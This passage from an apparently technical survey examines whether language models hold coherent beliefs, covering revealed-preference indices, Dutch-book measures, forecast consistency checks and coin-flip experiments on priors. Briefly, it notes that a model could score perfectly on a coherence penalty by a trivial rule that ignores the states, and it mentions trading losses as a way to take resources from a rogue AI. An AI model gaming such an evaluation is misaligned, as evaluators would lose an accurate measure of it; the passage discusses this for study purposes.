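In the example, the violation occurs only if both pairs count. The pair (5, 4) counts if *e* is above 4/5, and the pair (41, 40) counts if *e* is above 40/41. The violation therefore disappears at *e* = 40/41, which gives *E* ≈ 0.976 and a penalty of about 0.024. This is small for an agent whose implied odds on state 1 fell by a factor of at least four. If the second purchase had been (10, 56), which costs the same $122, *E* would have been 0.8. The penalty depends on how unequal the payoffs are, so an agent that nearly equalises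 them gets a low penalty no matter how much its implied beliefs change.

Federico Echenique and colleagues proposed a different index in 2023, based on how much beliefs or prices would have to change between purchases to make the data fit. This index depends only on the order of the payoffs, so it is the same for (40, 41) and (10, 56). Andrews prefers *E* for training because, as long as all payoffs are positive, it changes continuously with the model's choices and so can reward small improvements.

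To use the measure, an evaluator would assign the model a role, describe the states, and ask it to spend a budget on claims at many prices. No one needs to know which state will occur or which purchase is best. Andrews suggests including rewordings of each problem and having a second model search for problems that expose failures. The penalty could be a score in an evaluation or one term in a training objective. Andrews proposes similar penalties based on the cost efficiency index and, for stated probabilities, on the profit a bettor could guarantee.

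The penalty does not measure accuracy, so developers would still need other training signals. It would also discourage ambiguity aversion. Andrews cites work by Aguiar and Kashaev as evidence that revealed-preference conditions can help in training. They fine-tuned a forecasting model on synthetic data that satisfied GARP and found that it predicted consumers' choices much better. But that model was predicting other people's purchases, which is different from making its own choices consistent.

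An agent can also score perfectly with a simple rule that ignores what the states are. An agent that always buys equal numbers of claims on every state has *E* = 1 at any prices, and its choices fit any prior that gives every state some chance. An agent that always spends half its budget on each of two states also passes, with an implied prior of one half, even if one of the states is snow in Cairo tomorrow. Training on the penalty alone could therefore teach a model such a rule. An evaluator could detect this by changing the description of the states while keeping the prices fixed.

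Andrews reported in August 2026 that no one appeared to have tested language models for SARSEU or related conditions, and no such test seems to have been published since. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closest. It has models choose between two portfolios with stated average returns and risk levels, and tests whether one utility function fits the choices. Because the prompt supplies the returns and risks, the choices cannot show whether the model has a consistent prior of its own.

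### Sensitivity to expected utility

A model that samples its answers might buy (5, 4) in one conversation and (4, 6) in the next, and SARSEU makes no allowance for such noise. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead assumes that an agent has beliefs and utilities but follows them imperfectly. If *V*(*r*) is the expected utility of option *r*, with utilities running from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, the probability of choosing *r* is

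exp(*αV*(*r*)) / Σ exp(*αV*(*j*)),

where the sum runs over all available options. The parameter *α* is the agent's sensitivity to expected utility. At zero, the agent chooses at random, and as *α* grows, it chooses the best option more and more reliably. If two options differ by 0.02 in expected utility, an agent with *α* = 110 picks the better one about 90 percent of the time, and one with *α* = 52 about 74 percent.

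Helzner estimated *α* for two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at five temperatures each. In one task, the models chose which insurance claim to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles on urns, some with unclear contents. The models first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then chose one from a set of two, three or four. They made about 300 choices at each temperature. The table shows the estimated change in *α* for each one-point rise in temperature, with 90 percent intervals.

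| Model | Insurance claims | Urn gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −24.6 (−52.4 to −6.7) | −38.4 (−72.1 to −10.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.9 (−42.9 to 30.8) | −15.0 (−52.2 to 19.6) |

GPT-4o became less sensitive as the temperature rose, as expected when sampling becomes more random. On the urns, its *α* fell from about 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at 1.5. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance experiment could reliably detect only a slope steeper than about −36, so it could have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner warns against treating a higher *α* as proof that one model is more rational than another, because the estimate depends on the task and the statistical assumptions.

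The choices reveal much less about beliefs and utilities than about *α*. A 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5 has the same expected utility, 0.2, as a 25 percent chance of one worth 0.8, so an agent would choose the same way with either pair of values. Lotteries with stated odds can in principle separate beliefs from utilities, because they reveal utilities without involving the agent's beliefs. In Helzner's simulations, however, replacing 25 of 50 uncertain choices with such lotteries narrowed the intervals for utilities by only 0.8 percent. Doubling the number of uncertain choices from 25 to 50 reduced the error in *α* by 27 percent.

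The estimates also don't show that a single prior lies behind each model's choices. Helzner's method gives every gamble its own probabilities for the possible payouts, and each gamble's description contains enough numbers to allow any pattern of beliefs across the 30 gambles. The method doesn't require the probabilities of winning on red and on black from the same urn to add up to 1, so it could assign a high *α* and pessimistic beliefs about each colour to a model that avoided both bets.

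## Whether stated probabilities fit together

Researchers can avoid having to separate beliefs from utilities by asking a model for its probabilities directly. They can then test whether a single probability distribution agrees with all the stated probabilities. By de Finetti's theorem, someone can make a Dutch book against a finite list of stated probabilities if and only if no such distribution exists.

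Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that a ferry will sail tomorrow and 0.5 that it will not. If the model treats these numbers as fair prices, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the ferry sails and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. The two tickets cost $1.10 and exactly one pays out, so the model loses 10 cents whether or not the ferry sails. If the probabilities had added up to less than 1, a trader could have profited by buying both tickets from the model.

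One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If some distribution agrees with the list, every bet at the listed prices has an average gain of zero under that distribution, so any combination of the bets also averages zero and cannot lose in every state. For the other half, the outcomes can be written as pairs of numbers, (1, 0) if the ferry sails and (0, 1) if it does not. The coherent pairs of probabilities are the weighted averages of these two, which make up the line segment between them. The pair (0.6, 0.5) is not on that segment. For any list outside the coherent set, the trader can choose stakes that make a profit in every state.

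Andrews measures incoherence by the largest profit a trader can guarantee from tickets whose payouts add up to $1. With two tickets on the ferry that each pay 50 cents, the model loses 5 cents, so the measure is 0.05. By the duality theorem of linear programming, this is also the smallest limit on the change to each stated probability that still lets the list be made coherent. Here, changing each by 0.05, to 0.55 and 0.45, is enough. Measuring the change in probabilities suits language models better than measuring losses, since they lose no money in a hypothetical bet.

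The measure covers the whole list at once, which matters because a list can be incoherent even when every pair in it is coherent. If a model gives each of three horses a 0.4 chance of winning a race that one of them must win, any two of those probabilities are coherent together, but all three add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

### Judgments pulled towards one half

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They asked separately for the probability of each event and of combinations such as "A and B" and "A or B". They then put the answers into equations that every probability distribution satisfies, such as

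*P*(A) + *P*(B and not A) − *P*(A or B) = 0.

The answers deviated in the same way as people's. In equations with as many positive terms as negative ones, the errors roughly cancelled. In equations with extra positive terms, like this one, the total was too high and rose with the number of extra terms. Larger models gave totals closer to zero, but none was fully coherent.

A pull towards one half would explain this pattern. Zhu and Griffiths propose that the models answer as if they had imagined a few cases and combined them with a symmetric prior, as one would when estimating the unknown bias of a coin. With eight imagined cases and a Beta(1, 1) prior, an underlying probability *θ* becomes 0.8*θ* + 0.1 on average. Coherent values of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 for the three terms above would become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the two parts would add up to 0.60 instead of 0.50.

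Under the same pull, the probabilities of an event and its negation still add up to exactly 1, because the pull raises one by as much as it lowers the other. A model could therefore pass every negation check and still be incoherent. The evidence that the pull exists is stronger than the evidence for what causes it, because a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the results equally well.

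### Arbitrage checks on forecasts

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wrote ten checks for groups of related questions, so that they could evaluate forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. One check requires the probability of P times the probability of Q given P to equal the probability of both. They measured each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee in a market where errors near 0 and 1 are especially costly. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation allow a profit of about 0.010, while 0.89 and 0.01 allow about 0.057. Andrews's measure is 0.05 for both pairs.

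Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed only if the profit is at least 0.01, because a model's answers vary between runs. They think an election forecaster can still be useful if it gives a candidate 48 percent in one run and 50 percent in the next.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. It compared how much their forecasts violated the rules of probability with their Brier scores, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probability, but other checks gave little information about accuracy.

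Coherence and accuracy must be connected to some extent, because for any incoherent list of probabilities there is a coherent one that is closer to the truth whatever happens. If the ferry probabilities change from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45, the sum of their squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the ferry sails and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it does not. Such gains are too small to explain a correlation of 0.9, which more likely arises because stronger models are both more coherent and more accurate. In a second experiment, which supports this explanation, Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until they agree. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not on other checks, and its forecasts were no more accurate.

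### Reasoning through a hidden cause

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability,

*P*(*X*) = Σ *P*(*z*) × *P*(*X* given *z*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *z* of something the model must infer. In one problem, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives the accuracy of each type and the sources' track records. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. The probability that one of the sources, the Gazette, is careful is 0.258, and the plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. These numbers fit together, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. The model answers each question in a separate conversation, so it cannot adjust one answer to match another.

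The residual is the difference in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other answers. If the direct answer is 0.40 but the others imply 0.307, the log-odds are about −0.41 and −0.81, and the residual is 0.41 when calculated from the unrounded values. Near 50 percent, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A large residual could mean that the model's judgments conflict, or only that a small change of wording would have produced a different number. To separate these, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, such as "What is the probability that" and "How likely is it that". Residuals of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1 average zero, so they look like noise. Residuals of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 point to a conflict that persists. Potash estimates the size of the persistent part from

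(persistent residual)² = average of *r̄*² − *σ*²/3,

where *r̄* is the average residual over the three wordings and *σ*² is the variance between wordings. The subtraction is needed because three noisy residuals rarely average exactly zero, even if the model is coherent underneath.

| Model | Mean residual | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
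| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

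The direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their decompositions by an average of only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. The estimate of zero for Opus does not show that it is more coherent than Sol, because the interval extends to 0.14. DeepSeek V4-Pro was nearly exact on most problems but consistently wrong on a few. The persistent residual can exceed the mean residual because it is a root mean square, which gives large failures more weight.

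GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but more of Gemini's seems to persist across repeated answers. If so, averaging several answers would help GLM more than Gemini, because more sampling would not remove a persistent conflict. However, the intervals overlap and rest on only 83 repeated comparisons. Whether a conflict persists matters for proposals such as LawZero's Scientist AI, which would average a model's answers over possible hidden explanations.

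The models did well on purely numerical problems, and no model's mean residual was above 0.055. Most also handled prompts that described a machine's possible faults in words such as "usually". The failures were concentrated in claims with several linked parts, which Potash adapted from a dataset called HoVer. One such claim is that a publisher has its headquarters in a certain building and publishes a certain author, who writes about certain subjects. The whole claim is true only if every part is. Potash replaced the real names with invented ones so that the models could not answer from memory.

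When the prompts described the sources' reliability only in words, the mean residual on these claims was 0.80 for Haiku, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the verbal fault problems, Haiku's was 0.11 and Gemini's 0.08. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its decompositions, while Haiku's tended to be higher, as they would be if it overestimated the chance that all the parts were true together. Haiku and Gemini would therefore need opposite corrections, whereas the four older models that Zhu and Griffiths tested shared one pattern of error.

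Potash also tested probabilities under an intervention. In one problem, a battery's production line affected both whether technicians charged it slowly or fast and how well it lasted. DeepSeek gave 0.6735 as the chance that a battery would last if slow charging were imposed on it, but this is the share that lasted among batteries technicians had chosen to charge slowly. DeepSeek's answers to the separate parts were all correct and implied the right probability, 0.605. GLM made the same mistake for fast charging, but otherwise the models' answers about interventions agreed with their own calculations.

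Within every model, problems with larger residuals tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the residual was above 0.5, the average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when it was 0.1 or less. Part of this is arithmetic, because when two estimates conflict, at least one must be wrong. A user who doesn't know the correct answer could therefore treat a large residual as a warning that the direct answer may be inaccurate.

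A large residual does not show which estimate to trust. On problems with large residuals, Gemini's direct answers were further from the truth than its decompositions, while Haiku's direct answers were closer. A small residual does not prove that an answer is accurate either. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers had an average error of 0.34, about four times its mean residual, though some of that error comes from having to guess what number a word like "usually" stands for.

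Longer reasoning did not make the answers more coherent. The two most coherent models wrote the least, but their training also differs from that of the others. To avoid confusing the two differences, Potash compared the three wordings of the same question within each model and found no association between the length of the reasoning and the size of the residual. All seven models reasoned before answering, so the result does not contradict the finding by Tak and colleagues that models choose more coherently with reasoning than without it.

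### Separate conversations and single conversations

The prompts in Potash's experiment contain the evidence the model needs. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) instead asked about future events, for which models must rely on what they learned in training. For each of three rules, they gave ten scenarios to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B, which does not reason before answering. The table shows answers Gemini gave in separate conversations.

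| Rule | First event | Answer | Second event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election | 50% | A candidate who is not a Democrat wins | 55% |
| A stricter condition is no more likely | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 | 60% | Russia controls at least 75% | 80% |
| Rewording does not change the probability | An India–Pakistan conflict causes at least 1,000 deaths before 2027 | 3% | The death toll reaches four figures | 10% |

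When the questions were asked in separate conversations, a trader could have made a Dutch book against the model in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came one after another in a single conversation, the rate fell sharply for Qwen, to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma.

The high failure rates partly reflect a strict standard. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a failure, including Gemini's 50 and 55 percent, which Paleka and colleagues would accept. For the rule about stricter conditions, each scenario has six thresholds, and a single pair in the wrong order counts as a failure. One negation scenario is also faulty, because it asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as head of Tesla and whether he will still be in charge. If he resigned, both would be false, so the two probabilities could properly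 add up to less than 1. Neither the strict standard nor the faulty scenario explains answers of 3 and 10 percent for the same death toll.

Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but do not carry a common representation of their beliefs from one conversation to the next. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input. Once it has given a Democrat 50 percent, it can get the probability for everyone else by subtraction. Later answers therefore depend on the first number. If one conversation gave 3 percent for both descriptions of the death toll and another gave 10 percent for both, each would be coherent, but the two would conflict.

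The experiment does not rule out a stable underlying estimate that the model reports with a lot of noise. Averaging many answers to each question would test this, because averaging should reduce noise but not a real conflict. A model can also be coherent across conversations without carrying information from one to another. GPT-6.1 Sol came close in Potash's experiment because every prompt contained the same records, which led it to compatible calculations. Filbry and colleagues rely on coherence within a single conversation for their experiments on belief updating.

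### Goldstein's argument that models cannot be coherent

Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024) argues that incoherence across separate conversations follows from how language models produce text. When asked for a probability, a model uses its token probabilities to pick one of the numbers it might write, instead of averaging those numbers.

In Goldstein's example, A and B cannot both happen, and the model divides its weight between three sets of probabilities:

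| Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. At temperature zero, the model answers 30 percent for A and 40 percent for B, because each of these answers has a weight of 0.4 and each alternative has 0.3. But it answers 30 percent for "A or B", because two rows give that answer and their combined weight is 0.6. The model would therefore buy a ticket that pays $100 if A happens for $30, buy one on B for $40, and sell one on "A or B" for $30. It loses $40 whether A, B or neither happens. A person with the same uncertainty could take the weighted average of the rows to get 21, 25 and 46 percent, which are coherent.

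Goldstein assumes that the same weights apply to all three questions, because the weights depend on the questions' meaning, and that the model is uncertain which number to write. Goldstein accepts that the argument would not apply to a model that was nearly certain of its answer, but expects training to prevent such certainty, because the text a model learns from contains varied answers.

Potash's results count against that expectation for some questions. On the purely numerical problems, GPT-6.1 Sol's mean residual was 0.000 to three decimal places. A model that works out the answer before stating it can put nearly all its probability on one number, however varied its training text was. Developers also reward reasoning models for correct answers, which favours the right number over other plausible ones. Goldstein's argument is stronger for forecasts and verbal evidence, where no calculation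 fixes the answer, but even there it doesn't imply that the incoherence is large. If all of a model's likely answers to each question lie within a percentage point or two of each other, the conflicts between its answers to different questions will also be small.

The argument also does not explain all the incoherence that Potash found. If a model samples its answers from the table above, its average answers over many conversations approach 21, 25 and 46 percent, so the conflict disappears. Averaging may not work as well for the law of total probability, because checking that law involves multiplying answers that were averaged separately. But a conflict that persists after rewording could also come from a mistake in combining the parts of a claim, which can happen even when the model does not have to choose between likely numbers.

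Goldstein allows that a model could be coherent within one conversation, where it can take its earlier answers into account. He suggests that the agent may then be the model in that conversation. The low failure rates Filbry and colleagues found in single conversations fit this view. This possibility also limits Goldstein's proposal that people could use money-losing trades to take resources from a rogue AI system, because a system that kept a record of its trades in the context could avoid contradicting them.

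### A model that outputs probabilities directly

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with a probability and no text. Jev's probabilities were incoherent, even though a model that writes no text should not face Goldstein's problem of choosing between likely written numbers.

Li and colleagues used 160 problems in which exactly one of three labels applies. For example, one sentence may entail another, contradict it or do neither. They asked Jev whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what the variation between identical requests would produce. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1.

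The pull towards one half that Zhu and Griffiths proposed would explain part of this. It would raise the average probability of a single label from 0.333 to 0.380, which is what Li and colleagues found. It would also lower the average for "one of the other two labels" from 0.667 to 0.620, and Jev's average was 0.624. But when the question was whether the label was "not" the one named, which describes the same event, the average was 0.674. The wording must matter too, but Li and colleagues could not measure how much because they used only one wording for each type of question.

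For comparison, Qwen3.8-27B answered the same questions with reasoning turned off. Its "yes" token probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.293 on average. The sum of its stated probabilities was off by 0.122. The token probabilities usually added up to less than 1, and in 196 of 480 pairs they favoured "no" for both the statement and its negation. The stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1 on average. Both are candidates for a model's prior, yet they erred in opposite directions on the same questions. Qwen's token probabilities also violate Goldstein's assumption that they depend only on meaning, so this model was incoherent even before it output a word.

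Jev's probabilities for the options in a multiple-choice question always add up to 1 because the format requires it. They differed by an average of 0.09 from the probabilities it gave for the same labels in yes-or-no questions.

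## Priors and prediction in coin-flip experiments

A language model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although nobody trained it on such lists and its parameters do not change while it processes the prompt. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that this in-context learning works like Bayesian updating.

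Their argument starts from the training text. A short biography tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, while a recipe follows another pattern. To predict the next word well, a network has to work out which pattern, or concept, the document follows. An ideal predictor would compute

*P*(output given prompt) = Σ *P*(output given concept, prompt) × *P*(concept given prompt),

where the sum runs over all concepts. This is also how a Bayesian predicts a coin of unknown bias, with the concept in place of the bias. Each example in the prompt shifts weight towards the concepts that fit it.

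Xie and colleagues proved that in a simplified artificial language, such a predictor's answers approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided the concepts are different enough to tell apart. The proof assumes that the network has learned the distribution of its training text perfectly. Small networks they trained on this language learned from examples, but their accuracy depended on the order of the examples.

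### Order and the martingale property

An agent who believes that all flips come from one coin with a fixed bias should have exchangeable probabilities, meaning that every reordering of a sequence has the same probability. Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, a particular sequence of *h* heads and *t* tails has probability *h*! × *t*! / (*h* + *t* + 1)!. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses this formula as a benchmark for networks. For two heads and a tail, it gives 2/24, or 1/12. Multiplying the agent's successive predictions gives the same answer in any order. For example, heads, heads, tails gives 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

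De Finetti proved the converse for infinite sequences. If an agent's probabilities are exchangeable, the agent predicts as if it had a prior over the coin's bias and updated it by Bayes' rule. This is a representation theorem for predictions, as Savage's is for choices. As *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out, the theorem applies to a language model only if the model's predictions are exchangeable.

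Exchangeability also implies the martingale property, that an agent's present probability equals the average it expects for its future probability. After one head, an agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If that flip lands heads, the agent's next prediction will be 3/4, and if it lands tails, 1/2. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3, so the agent will change its prediction after the next flip but expects no change on average.

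Suppose a model also predicts 2/3 after one head, but moves to 0.9 after a second head and 0.4 after a tail. Weighted by the model's own probabilities for the second flip, those two predictions average 0.73, so the model in effect gives the third flip a 73 percent chance of heads, compared with 67 percent for the second. If it trades at those prices, it will sell a $1 ticket on heads in the second flip for 67 cents and buy one on heads in the third for 73. Both flips come from the same coin, so the tickets have the same expected value whatever the coin's bias, and the model loses about 7 cents on average.

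This is not a Dutch book, because the model still profits if the second flip lands tails and the third heads. A model that generates text one token at a time also assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and its predictions are the conditional probabilities that follow from these, so in that sense it always conditions. A failed martingale test shows that the model treats some flips differently from others, which would make sense for a coin whose bias changes but is a mistake if the flips are known to be interchangeable.

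### A preference for heads

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" to small open models from the Gemma, Phi, Llama, Mistral and OLMoE families. They compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word. Every model favoured heads when the prompt included no earlier flips.

This initial prediction reveals less than a full prior would, because it does not show how quickly new flips would change the model's prediction. The preference for heads may come from how people write about coins rather than from a belief about how coins land.

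Gupta and colleagues then stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent. Instruction-trained models came closer to the stated chance, especially when it was 0 or 100 percent, but still leaned towards heads. In the Pythia family, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did not follow the instruction any better.

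Examples improved the models' predictions more than instructions did. When the prompt listed earlier flips of a biased coin, three were enough to bring the predictions of Llama 3.1 8B much closer to the coin's true bias. Even after 100 flips, the predictions did not match it fully. Larger Pythia models gained no more from the examples than smaller ones, and the largest often did worse.

To see how the models weighted old and new evidence, Gupta and colleagues used a coin that changed. The first 50 flips had a 75 percent chance of heads and the next 50 a 25 percent chance. They compared each model's predictions with a modified version of the Beta rule, which multiplies both counts by a discount factor *γ* before adding the latest flip:

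*a* ← *γa* + 1 if heads, or *γa* if tails,

*b* ← *γb* + 1 if tails, or *γb* if heads.

The prediction is *a*/(*a* + *b*), as before. With *γ* = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating for a coin with a fixed bias. With a smaller *γ*, older flips count for less, and the total weight of the record levels off at 1/(1 − *γ*) flips. The table shows the best-fitting values of *γ* and the total weight each implies.

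| Model | *γ* | Total weight of a long record, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The discount factors for several models do not support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the models broadly follow Bayesian updating and that most errors come from poor priors. After 50 heads and then one tail, the rule fitted to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would give heads a probability of about 0.47 on the next flip. An agent with a Beta(1, 1) prior who assumes the coin's bias is fixed would give it 0.96. If the tail had come first, the fitted rule would give heads a probability of almost 1. The order of the flips does not matter under any prior over a fixed bias, so the error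 lies in how the model weights the evidence.

However, the coin's bias did change in this experiment, and a Bayesian who thought that possible would also discount old flips. We would need to fit *γ* to flips of a coin with a constant bias to know whether the models discount old flips as quickly there. Quick discounting would explain why 100 flips were not enough for Llama, since a model that gives all 100 flips the combined weight of eight gains little from the longer record.

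*BayesBench* (2026) gave models 100 flips of a coin with a constant bias, one per turn of a conversation. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while larger models' predictions often moved close to 0 or 1 when the prediction from a Beta(1, 1) prior was far from either. But the prompt asked the models to predict the next flip, and the way to be right most often is to always name the likelier side. If a coin lands heads 75 percent of the time, a probability of 0.99 for the word "heads" could therefore reflect confidence that "heads" is the best guess, rather than an estimate that the coin has a 99 percent chance of landing heads.

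### Reading a prior from a chain of answers

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) tried to recover GPT-4's whole prior with a method from psychology. They told the model how many of ten flips had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. If it answered 60, they simulated ten new flips with a 60 percent chance of heads, gave it the new result and asked again. They ran 100 chains of this procedure for 12 rounds each.

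The method works if each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior. Suppose the biases in a large set of chains follow the prior. If we simulate flips from each bias and then replace that bias with a draw from the posterior given those flips, the new biases also follow the prior. In ordinary conditions, the chains approach the prior from any starting point.

GPT-4's chains moved towards the extremes, and most ended near 0 or 100 heads. Zhu and Griffiths compared this to the U-shaped priors that the same method had produced for people. The result implies that GPT-4's prior gives most weight to coins that land on the same side nearly every time.

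Cui and Yu (2025) showed in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* that a model with no prior could produce the same U shape. Suppose the model repeats the observed frequency, so that 7 heads in 10 lead to an answer of 70. The next ten simulated flips might include 8 heads, and the ten after that 9. Once a chain reaches ten heads, the model answers 100 and every later flip lands heads. Likewise, once a chain reaches zero heads, every later flip lands tails, so every chain eventually gets stuck at one end. The expected number of heads stays the same from round to round, so a chain that starts with 7 heads in 10 has a 70 percent chance of ending at all heads.

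If a model samples from a posterior, its chains should converge to the same distribution wherever they start, whereas if it repeats the observed frequency, the results should depend on the starting point. Cui and Yu tested this on six models by varying the starting point. GPT-4o mini's results depended on it almost exactly as repeating the frequency would predict. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each gave the same distribution from every start, but none of these distributions was U-shaped. Both Claude models' answers clustered around one half, while Llama's leaned towards tails. Nearly all of GPT-4o's chains ended at 100 percent heads, because the model avoided predicting zero heads and its chains could therefore get stuck only at the upper end.

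The method looks sounder for other quantities. Zhu and Griffiths also gave GPT-4 a man's current age and asked how long he would live, then drew the next age at random between 1 and the answer. In Cui and Yu's version, every model's chains converged to similar distributions whatever the starting age. A model that gave the lifespan that made the observed age most likely would predict that the man was about to die, and none of the models did this.

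Zhu and Griffiths used similar chains for events with no agreed answer, and obtained median dates of 2042 for superhuman AI and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These dates depend on the same assumption about sampling, which Cui and Yu did not test for such events. Even a perfectly Bayesian model can violate this assumption. For example, with a Beta(1, 1) prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, a model that calculates the best prediction will answer 67 every time instead of drawing a new bias from its posterior. The method may therefore work less well for reasoning models than for models that answer immediately.

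### Testing the martingale property

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested what happens when a model continues a sequence itself. Their example is a trial with 100 patients that compares a new headache drug with ibuprofen. Halfway through, the company has a language model simulate the remaining 50 patients many times and uses the average result to decide whether to continue the trial. The trial is designed so that the order of the patients doesn't matter, and the simulated patients add no new data. If the share of recoveries rises from 60 percent among the first simulated patients to 70 percent among the last, the drug looks better for no reason. Falck and colleagues call such changes "introspective hallucinations".

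Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In the coin experiments, they gave a model 50 flips with a true chance of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, then had it generate 25 or 100 more. They checked two consequences of the martingale property. The share of heads, averaged over many continuations, should be the same at every position, and the association between two flips should not depend on how far apart they are. They used a Bayesian model with a Beta(1, 1) prior to estimate how much variation to expect from chance.

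Most models passed both checks over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were much more common over 100 flips. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the larger GPT-3.

The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence against Bayesian updating, because longer sequences give small lapses more chances to occur. If a model has a 1 percent chance of going off track at each flip, it will do so in 22 percent of 25-flip continuations and 63 percent of 100-flip ones. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mainly on short continuations in their other experiments, but models still failed. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test when continuing a list of numbers from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed a task written in ordinary language about patients with or without a symptom and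 a disease.

Falck and colleagues also tested whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the Bayesian rate as they saw more flips. They estimated the coin's bias from each generated continuation and measured the spread of these estimates. With four times as many observed flips, and continuations four times as long, the spread should fall by about half. It fell too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few flips. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. A company that relied on Llama 2 or GPT-3.5 in a clinical trial could misjudge how much it would learn by recruiting more patients.

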